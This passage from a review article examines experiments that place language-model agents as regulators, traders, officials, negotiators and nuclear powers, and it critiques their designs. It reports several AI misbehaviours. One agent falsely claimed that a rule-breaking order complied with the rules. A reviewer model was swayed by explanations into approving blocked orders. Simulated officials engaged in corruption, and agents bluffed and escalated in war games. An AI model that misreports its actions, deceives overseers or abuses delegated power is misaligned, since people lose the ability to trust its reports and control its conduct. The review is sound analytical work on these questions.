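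In a second version, users could see the regulator's reputation and adopt the product only if it was good. A lenient regulator then loses the user's trust, so when enforcement is cheap, its payoff is 3.5 from enforcing the rules with a compliant developer and 0 from leniency. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and compliant. Mistral's became less so, with users refusing the product, developers breaking the rules and regulators not enforcing them. The theoretical model predicts this outcome when enforcement is expensive but not when it is cheap. However, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even when enforcement is cheap, so Mistral's agents may have failed to coordinate rather than miscalculated.

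Playing ten rounds brought GPT-4o's behavior closer to what the theory predicts. The agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while those playing users stayed distrustful. Mistral's agents cooperated less in the early rounds and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as the public's limited trust in AI. Some of the play could also be recall, because the core of the game is the inspection game, a standard textbook example, though they argue that the full game is too unusual for the models to have learned it from that data. Recasting the players as a restaurant, a hygiene inspector and a diner, with the same payoffs, would help show whether the users played by GPT-4o distrusted AI in particular.

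The agents chose without communicating, so they could not bargain. For example, the regulator could not offer leniency in return for a promise. The developer also could not exaggerate its costs, because the rules of the game fixed them.

### Submissions, orders and lawsuits

*Regulator-Manufacturer AI Agents Modeling* (Han and Guo, 2024) describes a more detailed simulation of medical-device regulation. A regulator issues guidance, and ten manufacturers with different profiles decide how to respond and submit products for approval. Each submission has scores from 1 to 10 for safety, effectiveness, compliance and adverse events. The simulation adds the first three scores, divides the sum by the fourth and approves the product if the result reaches a threshold.

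This design leaves little to negotiate, since a formula decides the outcome. It also takes the scores from the manufacturers' own submissions and includes no inspection, so a strategic manufacturer would report better scores. The manufacturers have some collective influence because their feedback slows the flow of new guidance, but an equation determines how much it slows.

In a note added in August 2026, Han and Guo explain that the simulation runs behind their quantitative analysis made no calls to a language model. The results are therefore not evidence about LLM agents, and Han and Guo recommend against citing them for substantive conclusions.

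*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as financial traders. Each trader started with 100,000 dollars and made 30 decisions over ten simulated days, under rules such as a limit on daily price changes or a ban on selling shares bought the same day. A program checked every order and blocked any that broke a rule or that the trader lacked the cash or shares to carry out. It blocked 8.9 per cent of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 per cent from Claude Fable and 18.9 per cent from Kimi K3. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5 per cent of its sessions, which counted as sessions without violations.

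A blocked order earned nothing and carried no fine, so breaking a rule was never more profitable than doing nothing. The figures therefore measure how carefully the agents applied the rules rather than how strategically they evaded them. In one session, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share price had risen 15.4 per cent, past the 10 per cent limit, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Some other errors occurred because the standard prompt left out information the agents needed, such as how many of their shares they had bought that day. Agents told to maximise profit had more orders blocked than those given neutral instructions. Instructions to avoid detection had no consistent effect, which is unsurprising because the game made detection inescapable.

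The same study tested models as inspectors, asking them to judge whether each of 900 marked trades was part of a scheme such as placing large orders and then cancelling them. On a score that balances false alarms against missed cases (100 is perfect), four models got between 60.6 and 70.9. A simple statistical classifier got 89.2, though it had learned from 900 labelled examples and the models had none. The models did 8 to 18 points better when account names contained hints about their owners' roles, which a real manipulator would not provide. A computer program generated these trades from templates, so the inspectors faced no opponent trying to fool them.

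The most relevant result for regulation comes from a third test, in which models reviewed 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed earlier, half of which the program had blocked. Claude Fable mistakenly approved 8 of the 128 blocked orders when it saw the rules, DeepSeek's position and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw DeepSeek's explanation, and 2 when the prompt told it to check that explanation. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. DeepSeek had not written its explanations to persuade a reviewer, and the reviewing models could not ask it questions.

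Neither of these simulations has a court. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one, along with a legislature and an enforcement agency, all run by LLMs. The court can punish only what existing law forbids. When agents bring cases that no law covers, the legislature can create, change or remove laws. In a simulation of labour exploitation, Wang and colleagues report a cat-and-mouse dynamic in which vulnerable people were better off when the legal system was transparent and worked well.

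This simulation is closer to a strategic contest than a formula for approving devices, but its outcomes are hard to evaluate because another LLM, called the Game Master, interprets the agents' actions and decides the consequences. Without a fixed table of payoffs, an employer's best response can't be calculated, so a new form of exploitation might reflect the employer's strategy or the Game Master's storytelling. The simulation represents corruption only as a probability that the court's judgment changes, not as a judge's decision to take a bribe.

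### Officials who might abuse their power

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested whether agents in public office would abuse their power of their own accord. The question is becoming less hypothetical, since Albania has appointed an AI bot as a minister to tackle corruption, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in the paper.

Each agent in the experiment represented an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a supreme court. They acted in one of three imaginary governments, which the paper labels communist (21 institutions under a concentrated executive), socialist (23 institutions with an elected parliament and a mixed economy) and US federal (28 institutions with separated powers). The agents could act in public, and in some versions they could also send private messages and transfer money. A Game Master decided how events turned out and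 was instructed not to introduce corruption itself.

Gemini 3 Flash then checked each transcript, segment by segment, for 14 kinds of misconduct, from bribery to regulatory capture, in which a regulator systematically favours the firms it oversees. It scored each segment from 0 to 5 on abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment had a weighted average score of 3 or more and Gemini's confidence was at least 70 per cent. The table shows the percentage of runs with a governance failure. Most figures come from ten runs, but those for GPT-5-mini come from eight to twelve.

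| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| **Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters** | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| **Qwen3.5, 2 billion** | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| **Qwen3.5, 4 billion** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Qwen3.5, 9 billion** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. This fits GPT-5-mini and Claude. GPT-5-mini's rate varies by 57.5 points between governments and Claude's by 70, while the two models differ by at most 47.5 points under the same government. But much of the table falls under the exception. Under the socialist template, the rate ranges from 10 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for three of the Qwen models, which is a wider gap than any single model shows between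 governments. They attribute the Qwen failures to greater capability, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model.

The samples are also small. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5-mini runs from 47.3 to 99.7 under the communist template and from 6.7 to 65.2 under the socialist one. Even a reliable difference would be hard to explain, because the three governments differ in size, offices and economies as well as oversight. A clearer test would run the same government with and without an audit office.

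Using a model as the judge adds further uncertainty. Human annotators checked 200 segments and agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's positive findings, while the judge flagged 74 per cent of the segments that the annotators considered corrupt. The paper concludes that its rates are slightly too low. That would be reasonable if the table gave the share of corrupt segments, but it counts runs, and a single flagged segment makes the whole run a failure. The judge can therefore miss a corrupt segment without changing the result if it flags another in the same run, but one false alarm is enough to make a clean run count as a failure. With roughly 150 segments per run, a false alarm in just one segment per thousand would make about 14 per cent of clean runs count as failures.

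The judge may also confuse corruption in the story with corruption by the agents. One of the paper's examples of bribery describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers. If a ministry's agent wrote this in a report on smuggling, it might have been reporting corruption as its job required. The experiment also assigned no payoffs to bribes or honest service, so it cannot show whether an agent that broke the rules was pursuing its own interest or continuing a familiar plot.

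According to the paper's abstract, light safeguards can reduce the risk in some settings. One such safeguard was a short charter that banned bribes and collusion and required agents to disclose conflicts of interest. But the paper does not report failure rates with and without the charter, and its appendix lists that comparison as not run.

### Negotiating with secret interests

The closest experiment to regulatory bargaining is about planning permission rather than enforcement. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise that teachers use to train human negotiators. In one version, a company that wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, an environmental group, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and Aberdeen's governor. They must settle five issues: the size of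 the grant, where to build, how far to protect wildlife, how much to compensate the other cities and how many jobs to reserve for union members. The options allow 720 deals.

Each party has its own secret points for every option, up to a total of 100, and a minimum total that it will accept. The company needs 55. In one game its agent considered a deal with a grant of 1.5 billion pounds (29 points), compensation of 200 million (10) and two union jobs for every non-union job (5). The deal also put the buildings on land and required the company to improve the environment, but neither term earned the company any points. The total was 44, so the agent asked for a grant of 2 billion (35) and compensation of 100 million (15), which raised the total to exactly 55.

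The parties speak one at a time for 24 turns, and the company then proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties get their minimum, including the company and the ministry, which can each veto it. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 pass this test and 12 give all six parties their minimum.

Groups of GPT-4 agents reached a successful deal in 81 per cent of negotiation games and a deal that satisfied every party in 33 per cent. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 20 and 8 per cent, partly because 19 per cent of its proposals fell below the proposer's own minimum. Raising the minimums until only 17 deals were acceptable cut GPT-4's success rate to 30 per cent.

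The default prompts told these agents to accommodate others and to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested greedy agents, which tried to maximise their own points while still reaching a deal, and saboteurs, which tried to prevent a deal by isolating another party. Both types lowered GPT-4's success rate, and a greedy company lowered it most.

The parties' interests were also less secret than they seem. Before anyone had spoken, GPT-4 agents correctly guessed 61 per cent of the other parties' preferred options from the project description. A regulator cannot infer a dairy's costs from its name the way an agent can infer that an environmental group wants to protect wildlife.

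*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. Two of DeepSeek's reasoning models reached successful deals in 90 and 95 per cent of games, so the original version is no longer very difficult. But the ranking of models depended on the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of games about the original project but in none about another project, which had been among the easiest for GPT-4.

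The replication also found errors in the original code that could inflate success rates. One lowered the company's minimum by 10 points, and another used the company's last readable proposal when its final one was unreadable. A third showed an agent's private notes to the others whenever it omitted a formatting tag. This error accounted for most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in the new runs.

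A more basic problem is that reaching a deal requires little strategy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party takes the latest proposal and changes issues in its own favour, in random order, until the proposal meets its minimum. The program doesn't estimate what the other parties want. Groups of these programs succeeded in 63 per cent of games and satisfied all six parties in 47 per cent, more often than GPT-4 did.

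The next table compares the original GPT-4 results with the replication's results for two other models. Each figure is the percentage of games that ended in a successful deal, and each experiment had 20 runs.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All parties told to compromise** | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| **Environmental group greedy** | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| **Company greedy** | 27 | 45 | 50 |
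| **All parties greedy** | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| **Saboteur chooses its target** | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| **Saboteur has an assigned target** | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy company does damage in all three models, though only a little in GPT-4o mini. This makes sense because the company has a veto and the last word. The damage from a greedy environmental group or a saboteur did not replicate, and GPT-4o mini's groups reached more deals with a saboteur than without one. The other parties may have united against the saboteur, but nobody has tested this. In both studies, however, the saboteur's assigned target got fewer points. An official who tracked only the rate of agreement would miss this, because a deal can pass even when it leaves one party worse off.

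This experiment has the most realistic negotiations of all these studies, but it ends once the parties agree. Nobody checks whether the company protects the wildlife as promised, and nobody can sue. The table compares each study with the elements of regulatory bargaining.

| Study | What it includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Buscemi and colleagues** | Enforcement, repeated rounds | Hidden costs, offers, litigation |
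| **Han and Guo** (design only) | Self-reported scores, repeated submissions | Offers, inspection, litigation |
| **Luo and colleagues** | Inspection | Hidden costs, offers, litigation |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Courts, enforcement, changing laws | A regulator that bargains with a firm |
| **Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru** | Messages, audit offices and courts | Payoffs, including the cost of complying |
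| **Abdelnabi and colleagues** | Secret interests, offers, vetoes | Inspection, litigation, later dealings |

None of these studies has a firm exchange real offers with a regulator that doesn't know the firm's compliance costs but can inspect the firm later. They therefore don't show whether an agent playing the firm would exaggerate its costs, or whether an agent playing the regulator would believe it. Claude Fable's mistaken approvals more than doubled after it read explanations, even though nobody had written them to deceive it. That is a reason to test what happens when a firm does try to deceive the regulator.

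## How do agents behave as negotiating states?

Unlike a regulator and a dairy, which can take their dispute to court, states that sign a treaty usually have no higher authority to make the other side keep its word. A promise between states therefore holds only if keeping it benefits the state that made it, either directly or because breaking it would bring retaliation.

Suppose two states decide each year whether to keep tariffs low or raise them. The table shows each state's gains from trade, in billions of euros.

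| | State B keeps tariffs low | State B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps tariffs low** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 12 |
| **State A raises tariffs** | A: 12, B: 5 | A: 7, B: 7 |

In a single year, the states face the same dilemma as the two towns on the river, so both raise tariffs and get 7. A treaty to keep tariffs low doesn't change these payoffs, so each state still gains 2 by breaking it.

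Now suppose that any breach leads to high tariffs on both sides in every later year. A cheat gains 2 once and then loses 3 a year. If p is the probability that trade continues for another year, the expected number of later years is p/(1 − p), so keeping the treaty pays when

3 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 2, which means p ≥ 0.4

Retaliation also hurts the victim, which would be better off returning to low tariffs, so a state that cheats may hope to negotiate a return to them. If the states know which year is the last, backward induction removes the deterrent altogether.

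Some treaties can hold without a threat of punishment. If raising tariffs alone would leave a state worse off, perhaps because its factories need imported parts, it would keep them low as long as the other state did. Both states raising tariffs would still be an equilibrium, so a treaty would help by giving each state reason to expect low tariffs from the other. A test of how agents handle treaties has to let them break their promises and let the other side respond.

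### Trade deals that software carries out

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiate tariffs on behalf of six invented countries. Each country has import and export targets that the others can't see. A game lasts five years, and the countries negotiate in the first quarter of each year.

One country invites another to negotiate, they settle which products to discuss, and they exchange offers in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. If they agree, software translates the deal into specific terms, such as a tariff rate or a share of the importer's purchases, and sends them to both countries to sign. The software rejects terms it can't interpret or that refer to nonexistent trade routes. Signed terms take effect automatically.

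A deal between two countries also affects other countries. Suppose a country buys 50 per cent of its cobalt from A, 30 per cent from B and 20 per cent from C, then promises to buy 60 per cent from C. The software cuts A's share to 25 per cent and B's to 15 per cent. Exporters can also promise more than they can ship. If an exporter owes buyers 150 units but can produce only 100, each buyer gets two-thirds of its order, provided they all have equal priority.

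Every LLM agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. PromptLLM was told to reason step by step, and MemoryLLM could also look up earlier talks in the same game. TACTIC, the researchers' own design, added profiles of its partners, a planning step and a review of what past deals had delivered. In each game, one type of agent ran three countries and another ran the other three. An Economic Health Index from 0 to 100 combined growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and progress towards the trade targets.

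| Agent | Agreement rate (%) | Trade targets met (%) | Economic Health Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choices** | 15 | 9.2 | 38.4 |
| **Fixed rules** | 35 | 28.4 | 46.9 |
| **PromptLLM** | 75 | 43.6 | 57.1 |
| **MemoryLLM** | 80 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| **TACTIC** | 85 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The agreement rate ranks the five agents in the same order as the index does, so Kong and colleagues' conclusion that it is a poor guide to what the deals are worth holds only for the size of the differences. PromptLLM's agreement rate was 40 points higher than that of the fixed rules, and its index was 10.2 points higher. TACTIC's agreement rate was only 10 points higher than PromptLLM's, but its index was 11.7 points higher.

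Some agreements were too vague to become valid terms, and others were valid but delivered little. One manufacturing country negotiated broad access for its machinery, but the unmet part of its export target fell only from 24 to 21 per cent. A narrower deal that specified a share and a tariff cut reduced the unmet part to 10 per cent.

Neither failure amounts to breaking a promise on purpose. Because the software applies whatever both sides sign, these agreements are closer to enforceable contracts than to treaties. Countries can change their own import barriers without consent, which might let them undo a tariff cut, but the paper doesn't count such reversals. It also doesn't separate exporters that overpromised deliberately from those that miscalculated. The study is good evidence about whether agents can turn negotiations into workable trade policy, but it provides little evidence about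 whether they would honour a treaty they could break.

TACTIC's memory includes a mild form of retaliation, since it lowers its trust in partners that fail to deliver. Over 20 successive games against PromptLLM, TACTIC's index rose from 58.2 to 73.2. The index of a version that forgot everything between games also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2, so the final gap of 8 points is a better estimate of how much remembering earlier games helped than TACTIC's full 15-point rise. That estimate comes from three series of games, and the same team designed both the agent and the environment.

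### Promises before an attack

In Chupilkin's game, agents chose between attack and restraint and could break any promise they made. They had no tariffs or other terms to bargain over, so the study concerns conflict rather than policy. Letting the agents send public messages reduced the share of games ending in an attack by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked, with or without messages.

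Fewer games ended in an attack when agents could send each other messages, but the timing of the attacks suggests that what the agents said was not the reason. Without messages, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first period. With messages, 34 did, 33 of them in the first period. According to Chupilkin's description, agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, so the entire difference of 18 games arose before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the agents held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the prompt's description of a message log suggested cooperation. Games with no attack in the first period nearly always stayed peaceful, whether the agents could talk (46 of 47) or not (28 of 29).

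Each agent also wrote down its reasoning, which the other never saw. Chupilkin classified these notes by recurring phrases. Trust or signalling was the main theme in 14.0 per cent of them when agents could send messages, compared with 5.1 per cent when they could not. Telling agents the number of periods raised the share of notes based on backward induction from 1.2 to 27.3 per cent.

The public messages differed by model. Sonnet wrote mostly about trust and Gemini about shared gains, while GPT-5 openly argued for attacking in 48.6 per cent of its messages. Chupilkin classified the public and private texts separately and does not report how often an agent promised restraint and then attacked. But lies had little chance of working in this game, because 33 of the 34 attacks came before the victim could have read a promise.

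GPT-5 also proposed rules, including one that required an agent to announce an attack a round in advance so that both could attack together. The rule gives agents no incentive to comply, because a surprise attack on a passive opponent yields more than a mutual attack. The surprise attack also ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate. The only deterrent is the loss of future peaceful rounds.

### War games and Diplomacy

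Much of the other research that casts language models as states is about war. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the second study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than people. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's original, weaker claim that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the two 2024 studies.

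Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of low-stakes turns, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced.

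Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one deadline game, it had often announced stronger action than it took, then chose a large nuclear campaign on its final turn. Payne treats this as a model exploiting its reputation for bluffing. However, GPT-5.2 had announced exactly that campaign, and its opponent mistakenly discounted the announcement. A random accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out war.

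In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that models avoid concessions to protect their reputations. The design may also be partly responsible, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession could not lead to a deal that benefited both sides, as low tariffs can. The finding is worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice in a military crisis, but it doesn't show that the same models would refuse to compromise on trade.

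Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory, involves much more negotiation. Players form alliances by exchanging messages, then move simultaneously, and they can break their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss. In the tariff example, by contrast, keeping the treaty raises the two states' combined gains from 14 to 20.

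Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found signs that promises may restrain a model even when nobody enforces them. They compared OpenAI's o3 with Kimi-K2, another strong model, as France against the same six opponents. On a measure of survival and territory, o3 scored 3.1 points higher when players could not send messages but only 0.65 points higher when they could, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, though Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from being able to talk. Aggression also depended on the instructions, and a more aggressive prompt raised a smaller model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

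Other tests are even further from bargaining. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions based on replays of a military war game and involves no negotiation. On the questions about reading the battlefield, people scored 79.9 and the best of four models scored 58.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, which brings it closer to questions that states settle by treaty.

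### Climate agreements without language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language models negotiate a climate treaty. The collective-risk dilemma is a game that represents climate contributions, but its players only choose how much to contribute and never draft an agreement. Most existing simulations of climate negotiations use reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts its choices to earn a higher numerical reward.

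*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, an environment where regions negotiate before choosing their climate and economic policies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) used a similar procedure with four identical countries over 70 simulated years. Each year, the countries offer one another cuts in methane emissions and request cuts in return, accept or reject the proposals, and then decide what to do. A country that breaks a commitment may face a penalty.

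Without penalties, the countries' combined costs from climate damage and policy were between 88.2 and 89.5, compared with 87.1 if all had made the same fixed effort. A low penalty reduced costs to between 85.1 and 85.9, though the countries still broke some commitments. Under a medium penalty, they broke none, and costs were about the same. Under a high penalty, they also kept their commitments but promised less, and costs ranged from 85.7 to 88.5. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that harsh penalties discourage ambition. This is plausible, but each setting had only three runs, and the results for medium and high penalties overlap.

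These penalties also need an enforcer, and the researchers point out that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead. The results don't carry over to language models, because the reinforcement learners acquired their behaviour by playing this game for reward, while a language model's behaviour is already shaped by earlier training.

The games in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) could still be useful for testing language models. They are based on position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. Parties make deals in pairs, and nobody can withdraw a commitment. Some goals bring benefits gradually, while others bring none until every required party has committed. If a forest fund needs three states, for example, the first to sign takes on an obligation that may never benefit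 it. A player therefore has to decide whom to approach first and which promises to make early.

In the tested version, all parties knew what the others wanted, though the design also allows hidden preferences. Benac and colleagues used planning programs and reinforcement learners as the parties, and no method did best in every type of game. A program that considered only immediate gains suited games where progress was gradual, but sometimes a party had to accept an early loss to make a later agreement possible.

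## Do agents follow the payoffs or the role they are given?

Most of the agents in these negotiations had a role, such as a ministry, a trading country or a party with a manifesto. A role describes what the agent should want, and so do the payoffs. When the two agree, the agent's choice doesn't show which one it is following. Suppose an agent plays the mayor of one of the two towns on the river, elected on a promise to clean it up. With the fine at 3 million euros, the promise and the payoffs both favour building. At 1 million, only the promise does, so the agent's choice helps show which one it is following.

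Policy simulations routinely assign roles to agents but rarely test whether the agents follow those roles or the payoffs. If agents follow their roles and ignore the payoffs, a simulated fine will do little to change their behavior, and the results will largely reflect how the personas were written.

### Industrialist, government, activist and citizen

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether agents follow payoffs or roles in a game for four agents. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or does not, an environmental activist campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizen buys green products or cheap ones. Each agent chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Each of the 53 scenarios has its own payoffs for the 16 possible outcomes.

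In 41 scenarios, four green choices form a Nash equilibrium and four harmful choices do not. In one of these, a carbon tax of 200 dollars a ton eliminates the profits from polluting. The reverse is true in the other 12 scenarios. In a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist gets a payoff of at least 9.5 from polluting and at most 3 from producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

In half of the conditions, each agent had a short persona. The industrialist's persona describes the head of a manufacturing conglomerate who prefers "profitability and flexibility" but could face harsh regulation after repeated scandals. In the other half, the agents were numbered players in a "strategic game". Within each half, Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents saw the full payoffs or had to infer them from the story. They ran every scenario five times with each of four small open models, which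 gave 205 games per condition in the green scenarios and 60 in the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium.

| Model and scenarios | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-8B, green** | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| **Mistral-7B, green** | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
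| **Qwen-7B, green** | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| **Qwen-32B, green** | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| **Llama-8B, harmful** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mistral-7B, harmful** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Qwen-7B, harmful** | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| **Qwen-32B, harmful** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |

When the agents had personas, only 4 of 480 games in the harmful scenarios reached an equilibrium, and none did when the agents could see the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference by itself. Only the two Qwen models reached an equilibrium often, and only when they had no personas and could see the payoffs. But in the green scenarios, Qwen-32B without personas reached an equilibrium in 96.1 per cent of games when it had to infer the payoffs and in only 16.6 per cent when it could see them.

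Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that assigning a persona is a governance decision, because it determines which outcome a simulation produces.

### What the equilibrium rate measures

The equilibrium rate helps show whether agents follow their payoffs, not whether they behave well. Agents that choose by their payoffs should reach an equilibrium whether it is green or harmful, so a perfect score in the harmful scenarios would mean that every game ended badly for the environment. An agent that always picks the green option without reading the payoffs would score 100 per cent in the green scenarios and 0 in the harmful ones, and Llama's scores were very close to these. The 12 harmful scenarios are therefore better evidence of whether agents follow the payoffs.

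An agent that always picks the harmful option would score 0 per cent in the green scenarios and 100 per cent in the harmful ones, while an agent that follows its payoffs would score 100 per cent in both. Qwen-32B's scores of 16.6 and 90.0 per cent are closer to the first pattern. The term "payoff-aligned", which Manoranjan and Gaikwad use for its behaviour in this condition, fits only the harmful scenarios. The new prompt may have replaced the model's earlier bias with one towards the harmful option, perhaps because the words "strategic game" suggested ruthless play.

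The prompt for numbered players left out the persona and also told them to choose on the basis of the payoffs, which the persona descriptions did not do. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of removing the role from the effect of stating a goal, and stating a goal was enough to change play considerably in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games. One reworded persona in the numbered-player study could have separated the two effects, because it kept the roles but told agents to maximise their numerical payoff and to use the persona only for style. The paper reports that its seven wordings produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average, but not how often this wording led to an equilibrium.

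The measure is also strict, because all four agents have to choose correctly in the same game. If each did so 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of games would reach the intended outcome. An activist who always campaigned could reduce the rate to zero even if the other three always followed their payoffs. Agents with personas did respond to the payoffs, so some may have followed them while others kept to their roles. In the harmful scenarios, between 28 and 58 per cent of their games, depending on the model, had a green outcome when the payoffs were hidden, and none did when the payoffs were shown. Some agents must have changed their choices, though not enough of them to reach an equilibrium.

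It is also unclear which equilibria the Qwen models reached. The paper labels every equilibrium in a harmful scenario a tragedy of the commons, but its detailed outcome tables record no tragedies in any condition. The 65 and 90 per cent figures are safest to read as the share of games that ended in some equilibrium, not necessarily one with four harmful choices.

### Loyalty, good manners or inability

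One Qwen-7B agent's explanation casts doubt on whether it was following its role. The agent was playing the industrialist in an economic crisis, with the payoffs hidden. It chose clean production even though it recognised that polluting would bring higher short-term profits and that the government had suspended enforcement. Its reasons were future penalties, sustainability and "corporate responsibility". The persona includes warnings about scandals and regulation but doesn't mention sustainability or responsibility, so the model seems to have played a more responsible industrialist than the prompt described.

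*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found a similar tendency in fiction. Models played characters less faithfully the less moral the characters were, and had the most trouble with traits such as deceitfulness. The paper suggests that safety training conflicts with playing such characters. Van Mulders and colleagues had a related concern when they trained a separate model for each Flemish party.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at every size of payoff. Gemini and Claude did the same when the payoffs were fractions below one. Designers therefore can't assume that a "selfish" persona will make an agent act more selfishly.

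Some agents may be unable to work out which action has the highest payoff. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table of 16 outcomes may be too much for the models to process. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for where such reasoning fails. They trained simple statistical models on a language model's internal activity to detect what it had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. These internal estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the model stated. But the models often failed to act on them, and choosing the best action given the internal estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. In the simplest games, the agents' only role was that of a player trying to score points, so loyalty to a role could not explain the failure.

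Inability could also explain why Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached an equilibrium in the harmful scenarios, even as numbered players. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that less capable models such as GPT-4o-mini kept to their assigned roles even when this lowered their reward. In a simulation, this could look like loyalty, although the agent may just have failed to respond to the penalty.

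### The same role in different words

Researchers need to know how much a result depends on the wording of a role before they attribute it to the role itself. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played a ten-round dilemma like the one between the two towns, both with the same strategic persona written in one of several formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version and 23.0 per cent with a more descriptive one, over 30 games with each. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

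When two agents play each other, a small difference in cooperation can grow, because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect. Against partners with fixed strategies, the same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. Ye and colleagues found that the difference grew similarly for Claude and Gemini, but DeepSeek's shrank when it played against itself.

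Results from other games are mixed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described one bluffing game in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed about 8 per cent of the time when the game came with a story and at least 65 per cent when it did not. Claude Haiku's rate stayed between 57 and 59 per cent in all three versions. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* recast its public-goods game as a community project, Llama's average contribution changed by less than 0.1 tokens, though this was a single run. Each study therefore has to measure how wording affects its own game and models. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a gap of 75 points between an "industrialist" and a "player" comes from the format of the text.

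### When a better reasoner is a worse stand-in

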